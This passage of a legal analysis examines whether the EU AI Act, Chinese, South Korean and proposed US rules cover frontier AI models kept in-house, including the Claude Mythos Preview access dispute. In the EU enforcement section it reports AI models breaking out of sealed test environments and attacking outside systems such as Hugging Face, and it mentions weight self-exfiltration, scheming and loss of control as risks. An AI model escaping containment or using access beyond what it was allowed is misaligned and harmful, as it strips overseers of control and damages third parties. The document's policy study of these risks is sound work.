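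The European Commission words the test slightly differently in its FAQ, where internal use counts as market placement "at least if" it is essential to something the company provides to others on the Union market, or affects people's rights there. The reference to the Union market narrows the example, because a service sold only in Saudi Arabia would not count. "At least" leaves room for the Commission to add other kinds of internal use later.

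The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was final, adds the condition that an exempt model must not be one with systemic risk, and attributes this to Recital 97. If that is right, no frontier model qualifies for the exemption, even if its internal use is not essential to anything. A developer whose EU staff used such a model through an in-house system would have the full set of duties. The Commission neither repeated the condition in its July 2025 guidelines nor withdrew it.

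### Is a model that builds its successor "essential"?

Suppose the company in the Gulf uses its model only to build a successor, and then sells the successor in the EU. The hardest question about paragraph 53 is whether the first model was essential for providing a product. Building a successor is also the internal use that worries researchers most.

There is a reasonable case that the first model was essential to the company's product. Without the code and experiments that model produced, the company might have had nothing to sell, or might have had a product only later. Lawmakers also had this kind of use in mind, since Recital 110 includes models that train other models among its examples of systemic risk.

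However, *providing* a product is different from developing one. Users would lose the service if the company switched off a model that chooses posts for them, but customers would notice nothing if it deleted the first model after training the successor. The first model may also be useful without being essential, for example if human engineers could have written the same code in a few more months. While that model is at work, nobody may know whether the successor will go on sale, so the company might learn only later that it had duties.

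Whether the Act covers the first model may depend on how much of its work ends up in the successor. The case for coverage is stronger if the first model wrote the successor's training text than if it only tidied up test scripts. Even then, the European Commission treats the two models separately for at least one purpose. A developer adding up the successor's training compute includes the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. On the present wording, research use alone probably does not count as "essential". A company that never sells any of its models has an even stronger argument against coverage, because there is no product or service for which the internal use could be essential.

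The law is clearer when a company sells one version of a model and keeps another. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the same developer later makes from that run is still the same model. Placing one version on the market therefore brings the whole model within the Act, including a stronger version, or one without safeguards, that only staff can use. A successor from a new pre-training run is a new model. The Commission admits that telling whether a company has released a new model or another version of an existing one may require technical details that are not public.

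### The research exclusions

Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, two exclusions for research might still exempt the model. Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if scientific research and development is the only purpose for which its developer built it and put it into service. A general-purpose model that also answers questions for the legal department has more than one purpose, so it would not qualify. The internal Anthropic model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis did scientific work, but it would not qualify either if staff also used it on products.

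Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for a way to tell them apart, because it makes a similar distinction by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes pilot-plant trials and improvements to full-scale production.

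By analogy, Pistillo would exclude small models that researchers train to show a particular fault they want to study, and models for research into how neural networks work internally. He also mentions a Google DeepMind model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, or ways to use chips more efficiently, would count as product-oriented.

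The analogy has limits, as he acknowledges. Size is a poor guide because some pure science is enormous. A 2012 paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. Purpose is not a reliable guide either, since a learning method that begins as pure theory can become the basis of the next commercial model. A court could instead follow the EU's data protection regulation, which does not mention scale and counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Far more of an AI company's work might then qualify.

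A company that sells nothing could argue that its research isn't product-oriented because it has no product. Pistillo's definition would defeat this argument, since he counts any work on increasing AI capabilities as product-oriented, whether or not a product exists yet. But the definition is his own proposal, and a court might prefer the ordinary meaning of the term.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads the exclusion as ending with any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the Act would not cover the training of an in-house agent, but it would cover the agent once EU staff began to rely on it. It is unclear whether the exclusion extends to every stage of training.

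In practice, the company may not be able to say when testing ended. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can move gradually from experiments to routine work, gaining users and permissions each month, without a single moment of deployment. A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could describe the whole period as development.

### Duties that begin before there is a provider

Some of the Act's duties seem to start during training, so it is puzzling that they depend on market placement. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and to be on a par with the most advanced models. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

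The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 18,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the seventh day and finish after about 58 days. But the company would know from its plan that the run would pass the threshold, so the notification could be due before training begins. The duties to assess risks and protect the model also apply throughout the model's life, which starts with the same run.

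All of these duties fall on providers, and under Article 3(3) a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market. If the duties applied only after that, no developer would have to notify during training, and the early deadline would be pointless. The notification duty must therefore bind at least some developers that have not yet released the model.

The European Commission looks at what the developer intends. In its earlier questions and answers, it acknowledges that Article 2(8) generally excludes development, but says that certain duties still apply to models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". Elsewhere, the Commission asks providers to notify it about models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". Its guidelines likewise refer to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market.

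This explains the deadline, but it also means that a developer with no plans to release its model in the EU may have no obligations under the Act, however large the model. The company in the Gulf could train a model at nine times the threshold without notifying the European Commission. Plans are also easy to change and hard for outsiders to check. The guidelines give no clear answer if the company has not decided where to release the model.

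Training compute determines which models need a notification and how early it is due, but training alone does not trigger the duty unless the provider plans to release the model.

### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter addresses internal use more than the Act does.

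Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. As Pistillo notes, Measure 4.2 allows them to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The risks they assess include a model's ability to automate AI research. Signatories also send the Commission a Model Report, which describes how the company has used the model, for example to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

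The Act requires much less paperwork for a model that never leaves the company. According to Kwon and Casper, the detailed Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so the main document covering internal models is the company's general safety framework. Serious incident reports are a partial exception, because developers must file them throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The Commission says in its guidelines that serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

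Companies also define their own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether a change to a model is large enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper worry that a developer could give an in-house model new tools and training every week, treat each change as minor, and never reassess the model. The developer might also describe its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

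The Code applies only to models the Act already covers. Signing it does not bring in a model that the company does not plan to place on the EU market, although a signatory could choose to follow the Code for such a model anyway.

### Excluding the EU, and entering it later

A developer can also supply a model to others without being covered by the Act. Suppose the company in the Gulf lets a Saudi software firm build the model into an app, and the firm sells the app in Germany. The European Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market, with the Gulf company as its provider, unless the company has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" (paragraph 59 of the guidelines). In that case, the duties pass to the software firm.

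The firm may be badly placed to carry them out, because it did not train the model and may know little about the training data or the tests. This gives the firm a reason to keep its app out of the EU, so the rule may protect people in the Union fairly well. The rule does not address risks at the developer's own site. A company that makes a restricted release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, might need such a clause, but a company that supplies nobody does not.

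If the company later decides to sell the model in the EU, it becomes a provider and the duties apply in full. It must appoint a representative in the Union before the release. It must notify the Commission, presumably within two weeks of deciding to enter the market, since it already knows that the model is above the threshold. It needs documentation of how it trained and tested the model, a public summary of the training content, a copyright policy and an assessment of systemic risks.

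Some of these obligations will be difficult to meet after the model is trained. The Commission expects the copyright policy to apply throughout a model's life, but a company cannot change what it has already trained the model on. The guidelines waive retraining where past actions cannot be corrected, but only for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A company that might want European customers one day therefore has a good reason to follow the rules from the start, but one that plans to keep its model in-house permanently does not.

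### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without closing the gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes its changes as "targeted". It mainly postpones the rules on high-risk systems and bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the articles on general-purpose models among the parts of the Act that the regulation leaves unchanged. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the scope provisions and the definitions of market placement and putting into service keep the wording Pistillo analysed in 2025. The Commission's guidelines page still shows the version of 18 July 2025.

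An amendment to the Act gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions for sectors such as law enforcement and finance. An in-house research agent would usually meet that condition. If the Act covers such agents at all, a developer with offices in several EU countries would deal with one authority for both the agent and the model.

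The Commission could now bring a case that tests some of these readings. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order safety measures and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for certain proceedings. The Commission's guidelines show how it would argue, but they do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

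The penalties would also be weak against a company that sells nothing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no turnover could owe at most €15 million. The European Commission cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model that only just reaches 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros.

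## What did the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview show about EU powers?

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, EU authorities wanted to examine the model but had no power under the AI Act to demand access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually negotiated access. Since August the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to models, but it is still unclear whether this power covers models that are not on the EU market.

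### Who could test the model in April

Anthropic said the model could find security flaws better than most humans and feared that a general release would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It instead set up Project Glasswing, in which chosen organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the core group was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations had access, but Anthropic did not name them.

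The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results about a week after the announcement. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps and averaged 22, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

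EU bodies had little information about Mythos. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was already in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but Politico got no answer when it asked whether those talks included Mythos.

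Britain's advantage seems to have been expertise more than legal powers. The Decoder attributes AISI's early access to its relationships with the companies, its technical staff of more than 100, and its record of testing at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to recruit specialists, and a legal right to the model would not have given the EU the people to test it.

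### Was the model on the EU market?

Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. She said a market release would have placed binding obligations on the company.

Supplying a model to a single organisation in the EU can be enough to place it on the EU market, even without a general release. Anthropic may therefore have placed Mythos Preview on the EU market in April if one of the 40 unnamed organisations that received it was European, or if Amazon engineers in Dublin used it. Anthropic could have replied that it had supplied American companies in America. Outsiders could not tell whether the model was on the EU market, because Anthropic had not published the full list of recipients or where they used it.

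The lawyers at CMS raise two other doubts. They find it unclear whether the Act's rule on output used in the Union would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack computers there. The argument for coverage looks weak because the victim of an attack does not use the output in any ordinary sense. Even if that argument succeeded, the rule would cover only the system, not the model inside it.

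Their other doubt concerns the exclusion for research and testing before release. They think Anthropic could probably rely on it, because Project Glasswing probably was not the kind of real-world testing that the exclusion does not cover. The project may not have been such testing, but that would not make it research. The partners were looking for real faults in software that people depend on, which is closer to ordinary use of a finished tool than to developing one.

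CMS has little doubt that Mythos was powerful enough to count as a model with systemic risk, and points out that the Commission can designate such a model, apparently even without evaluating it. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had not designated Mythos by 12 May. A designation would not have helped much, because it would have settled whether the model met the threshold, which nobody seriously disputed, but not whether Anthropic had placed it on the market.

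The Commission avoided these questions in public. In April its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said only that it was examining the possible implications under EU law. He mentioned the AI Act's duties on cyber risk and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. In May he said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that from August Anthropic would have to be under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. That is true of the company, because it sells other Claude models there, but it does not establish that the Act covered Mythos Preview.

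The case would have been even harder if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. Anthropic had supplied Mythos Preview to dozens of firms, so the main question was whether any of that supply was in the Union. Without any outside supply, the Commission would have had to rely on the less certain arguments about a company's own use.

### How ENISA obtained access

Regnier said that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic declined an invitation to the parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to have access. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access. The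 White House was another obstacle because, according to Schaefer, it opposed wider access on security grounds.

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, making it the first EU body to do so. On 2 June, Anthropic confirmed that it was adding 150 organisations in about 15 countries, including ENISA, CPO Magazine reported.

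The testing itself seems to have started much later. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it only in September, when the model was Mythos 5. ENISA had waited five months after the original Mythos announcement, but it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release.

Anthropic agreed to give access two months before the AI Office had any power to compel it. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement, and there is no public sign that it used its new powers to speed up the handover in September. It also has not said which configuration ENISA received. Anthropic also offers a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and testing one version may reveal little about another.

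The EU could press for access because Anthropic had announced the model and described what it could do. If Anthropic had used Mythos only internally and said nothing, the Parliament would have had no reason to hold a hearing, and the Commission might not have known what to ask for.

### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a closely related model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, by the company's account, ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed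 the department had sent the letter.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, so its exact legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic called it an export controls directive, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control law that required US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

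The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

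It is also doubtful that export law reaches as far as the order did. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of foreign access to American software. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to the weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on the weights would therefore restrict Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers.

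So the part of the order with the strongest legal basis concerned access inside the company, which is where the AI Act is weakest. Export control applies whether or not a model is on sale. But the department used it in response to a dispute about a public model, and it is a power to forbid access. It does not by itself require a developer to test an unreleased model or to tell anyone that the model exists.

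For the EU, the order also meant that the US government could cut off what Anthropic had just agreed to share. The Brussels think tank CEPS's commentary *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) criticizes the lack of any European say in the shutdown. The US government had evidently lifted or relaxed the order by September, since ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by then.

### What the AI Office has done since August

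According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office's new powers allow it to demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate models under Article 92. An evaluation can include access to the model itself and its source code. In the extreme case, the Office can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market under Article 93.

The Office still prefers to start with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, calls technical dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use the formal powers where dialogues are not enough. The Office also had few people for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, although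 the Commission was hiring more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies around the world received a request, according to MLex (2026).

By then the Commission had a more urgent case than Mythos Preview. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered outside systems during its own tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

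These incidents forced the Commission to comment on models that are not on sale. In September it told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at the two companies, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need an update if the testing exclusion covers such cases.

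In October, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower position. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither is a formal interpretation. The October position is also hard to find in the Act. An escape may mean that the testing exclusion no longer applies, because the model is acting in the real world, but a developer does not supply a model to a market by losing control of it. And if the rules apply only after an escape, they come too late to require the risk assessment and security that might have prevented it.

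The EU was nevertheless investigating both companies, Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. No fine, compulsory evaluation or formal decision about an unreleased model is publicly known.

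The AI Office may have an easier time arguing that the Act covers Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run as Fable 5, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the public release of Fable 5 in the EU would have brought both under the Act. CEPS describes Fable as a version of Mythos with guardrails, which suggests a shared run. But the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls Fable a smaller sibling, which might mean a separate run.

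The Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic without deciding any of this, because both are already providers of other models on the EU market. Articles 91 to 93 apply to providers, and the company in the Gulf has never placed a model on the EU market, so it could answer a request for information by denying that it is a provider.

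## Do laws aimed at public services or deployment leave the same gap?

Laws aimed at public services or deployment mostly leave the same gap. China's rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public, so they leave out in-house models. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a safety duty based on training compute, but it seems to apply only to companies that provide AI to others. A bill in the US Congress would cover a developer from the start of a training run, but its ban on deployment would apply only when a model leaves the company.

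### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, apply to services that use the technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China" (Article 2, translated by the law firm Han Kun, 2023). The same article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. Han Kun concludes that research and internal applications fall outside the Measures.

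The Measures apply to services offered to the public, and jurisdiction depends on where that public is. Article 2 sets no compute threshold, so even a small chatbot with users in Shanghai is covered. A model used only by its developer's staff is not covered, however large it is. The location of the computers doesn't matter. The company in the Gulf would come under the Measures if it opened its model to people in Shanghai. A Shanghai company that trained the same model without releasing it would not.

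China's trigger is narrower than the EU's. Supplying a model to a single European organisation can place it on the EU market, but a single Chinese customer would hardly count as "the public" under China's trigger. A restricted release to a few dozen Chinese firms would probably not meet it either, as long as the firms used the model only in their own offices.

The purposes of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are broader than their scope. Article 1 includes safeguarding national security (Digital Policy Alert's translation). Theft of an in-house model's weights could also threaten national security, but the Measures mostly concern what a service may generate and how its provider treats users. Article 1 also bases the Measures on the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A developer in China has to follow those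 laws whether or not it releases anything, but they protect networks and data and do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Later Chinese rules do not seem to have changed this. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, also addresses services. As a recommended standard, it could not widen the scope of the Measures anyway. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, has a new article on AI that sets tasks for the state, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. Regulators might later use that article as a basis for duties on developers.

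### South Korea's compute-based duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Article 32 requires an "AI business operator" to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a large AI system, to set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and to send the results to the ministry. The article applies once the computation used for training is "equal to or greater than the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree".

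According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions: the system must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on people's fundamental rights. Other summaries add impact on life and physical safety. A model that automates AI research or finds flaws in other people's software could plausibly meet both conditions even if it were never sold.

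Article 32 does not mention release. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by Eichen, explains that the duty falls on whoever trained the model. The developer must update its risk assessments every quarter and file its documents within three months of determining whether the model qualifies. A developer that plans its compute in advance could determine that well before launch.

The Act defines two kinds of AI business operator, and a company that trains a model and keeps it seems to be neither. Eichen describes the first kind, an AI developer, as an entity that "develops and provides AI", and Shin & Kim and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also include both verbs. The company has developed AI but has not provided any. The second kind, an AI-using business operator, provides products or services based on AI obtained from a developer. The EU AI Act's definition of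 a provider creates the same problem.

The ministry's guidelines also suggest that it understands the Act as a law about supplying AI to others. Eichen notes that, under the guidelines, using AI internally for experiments, testing or reference does not make a company an AI-using operator, and neither does using AI to develop its own products. However, the guidelines are not binding, and these exclusions do not settle how the Act applies to a company that trained the model itself.

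### A company that already sells AI in Korea

The answer is less clear for a company that sells one model in Korea and keeps a stronger one in-house. The company is already an AI business operator, and Article 32 refers to the compute behind a system, not to whether the operator has provided that system. Shin & Kim report that the Act's transparency duties do not apply to AI that an operator uses solely for its own internal business, but they mention no such exception to the safety duty. The Act presumably covers internal use by default, since otherwise the transparency rules would not need an exception for it.

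However, a company might count as an operator only for the AI it provides. According to Shin & Kim's own outline, the Act applies when companies "offer" high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, likewise treats compliance as a matter for market entry. The narrower reading seems somewhat more likely, but the ministry could reasonably argue for the broader one based on the wording of Article 32.

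If the company trains abroad, the ministry also needs a link to Korea. Article 4 extends the Act to activities outside the country if they "affect the domestic market or users", according to a summary from the Taiwanese university NYCU. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describe the rule similarly. The Act defines users as those who receive AI products or services, so a model that nobody outside the company can use has no users, and the link would have to be an effect on the domestic market.

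An in-house model could affect the Korean market if the company used it to run a service for Koreans, for example by choosing which posts they see. It could also affect the market if it escaped during testing and attacked a Korean company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An attack fits a rule based on effects much better than it fits the EU's rule based on supply, but under either rule the duty would begin too late to prevent the attack. If the model only writes code in Riyadh for its successor, its effect on Korea is remote until the successor goes on sale.

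The safety duty can apply to a company without Korean users, because an effect on the market is enough, but it probably applies only if the company provides AI to someone. Training in Korea would remove the question about effects abroad, but a company that provided nothing would still not be an AI business operator.

### How Korea counts compute and enforces the duty

At 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the Gulf company's model is also slightly too small for Article 32, but later work on the model could change that. The ministry has drafted a binding notice on how to carry out the duty, which would count all computation related to training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and data preparation. Another 10^25 FLOP, about 11% of the original run, would bring the model up to the threshold. Since engineers keep retraining in-house models, some could cross it gradually.

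The draft lets operators leave out computation that did not materially contribute to better performance. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects in its comments, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), that the draft does not define a material contribution. BSA also asks the ministry to say whether the duty applies to models or to systems. It wants the notice postponed because a study group the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure and which companies should have the duty.

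The accident rules would matter for in-house models if the Act covered those models. Eichen lists loss of control as an example of a safety incident, which an operator must report within 24 hours of learning of it. The draft notice has the same deadline. BSA thinks 24 hours is too short, and that 15 days is too short for a final report on the cause, the damage and how to prevent a recurrence. Either deadline would still have given the ministry information much sooner than waiting for a release.

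Enforcement is weak in any case. According to DLA Piper, the ministry can order a company that breaches Article 32 to correct or stop the violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which Shin & Kim expect investigations only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Eichen says the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period, but Shin & Kim say the grace period covers those orders too.

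A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative only if the ministry has previously fined it or it meets one of three size tests: yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. A company with no sales and no users meets none of the size tests, so the ministry would have nobody in Korea to send an order to.

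### An American bill that starts with the training run

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that could cover developers with no released product. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, and "taking steps to initiate a training run" counts. A company could therefore be covered before it has a working model or any customers.

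Section 4(a) would require every covered developer to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) would ban anyone not complying with these duties from deploying an advanced system. But "deploy" means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not stop a company from letting thousands of its own employees use a model.

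Section 4(c) of the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either 4(a) or 4(b), so a developer that refused to hand over the weights of an in-house model would owe the fine without deploying anything. Kwon and Casper's comparison of AI laws therefore goes too far in concluding that systems used only inside a company have "no enforcement mechanism" under the bill. The fine does not depend on revenue, and for a company that sells nothing, it would soon exceed the EU's maximum of €15 million.

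The ban might indirectly affect in-house models, because its wording makes deployment depend on whether the *person* complies with section 4(a), not on whether the particular model has been through the programme. If OpenAI refused to hand over an unreleased model, it would arguably lose the right to deploy any other system above the threshold. This would be a strong incentive for a company with products to sell, but not for the company in the Gulf.

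Kwon and Casper are right that detection is the more serious weakness. The Department of Energy can request materials only from a developer it knows about, and the bill does not expressly require developers to report a training run. They point out that a company could violate section 4(a) for years by using a powerful model internally, unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

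The bill also leaves open what taking part involves. It directs the department to "offer" testing but does not require a test before internal use or bar that use after a dangerous result. Even to release a model, the developer only has to comply with section 4(a), so the government could not block a model just for doing badly in the tests. The department would learn about risks that can arise during internal use, such as scheming and loss of control, and report to Congress on what permanent rules to adopt.

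### Would the American bill apply in the Gulf?

The bill's jurisdiction depends on use in interstate or foreign commerce. Its definition of that phrase comes from federal firearms law and includes commerce between a place in a US state and a place outside it. An American company that trained a model in Riyadh and had engineers using the weights in California could plausibly meet this test. Kwon and Casper say that internal research would "arguably" count as use in commerce. A Saudi company that kept its model in Riyadh and had no dealings with the United States would not meet the test.

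American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American company. The statute covered commerce between a state and any place outside it, but the Court did not consider that clear enough. The bill's definition is similar, so a developer could argue that the bill does not cover a training run in Riyadh.

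The government could point to the word "owns" in response to that argument. An American parent company that owns the system is a covered developer even if a foreign subsidiary trained it, and the department could send its request to the parent in the United States. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly applying the duties to systems trained abroad.

None of this is binding yet. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as under deliberation and records no action since its introduction on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

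### What the Gulf hosts require under ordinary law

A developer that rents an ordinary data centre in Riyadh, outside any hub, faces no AI statute, but some of Saudi Arabia's general rules apply earlier than the laws on public services. The personal data law covers the collection, processing and transfer of personal data, and CMS considers it directly relevant to training. If the training text contains personal data, the developer can have duties from the first day of training, but those duties protect only the people whose data is used.

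Cybersecurity rules are more relevant to safety because they could make the weights harder to steal. CMS says that the National Cybersecurity Authority's controls include secure development and monitoring, but they apply within "regulated entities", and a private foreign developer may not be one. Rules from the telecoms regulator, CST, mainly affect the data centre's operator, which may know how much power a customer uses but not what the customer is training.

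Saudi Arabia's National AI Ethics Principles apply much more widely, to public, private and nonprofit organisations throughout the life of an AI system, so they would cover an in-house model. They also refer developers to international standards on managing AI risk. But like the Kingdom's other AI guidelines, they are not binding.

The United Arab Emirates had taken a similar approach by 2025. It had a federal data protection law from 2021 and a non-binding federal charter on the development and use of AI from 2024, but no general federal statute on AI models. Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own civil and commercial laws, had a rule on autonomous systems that process personal data. Like the Saudi data law, that rule protects the people whose data is processed and does not address a model's dangerous abilities.

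### The triggers side by side

The table compares the three texts with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US entry describes a bill, not a law in force.

| | Trigger | Threshold | Jurisdictional link | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the market | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | Union market | Covered only on disputed readings, or if essential to a service for others or affecting people's rights |
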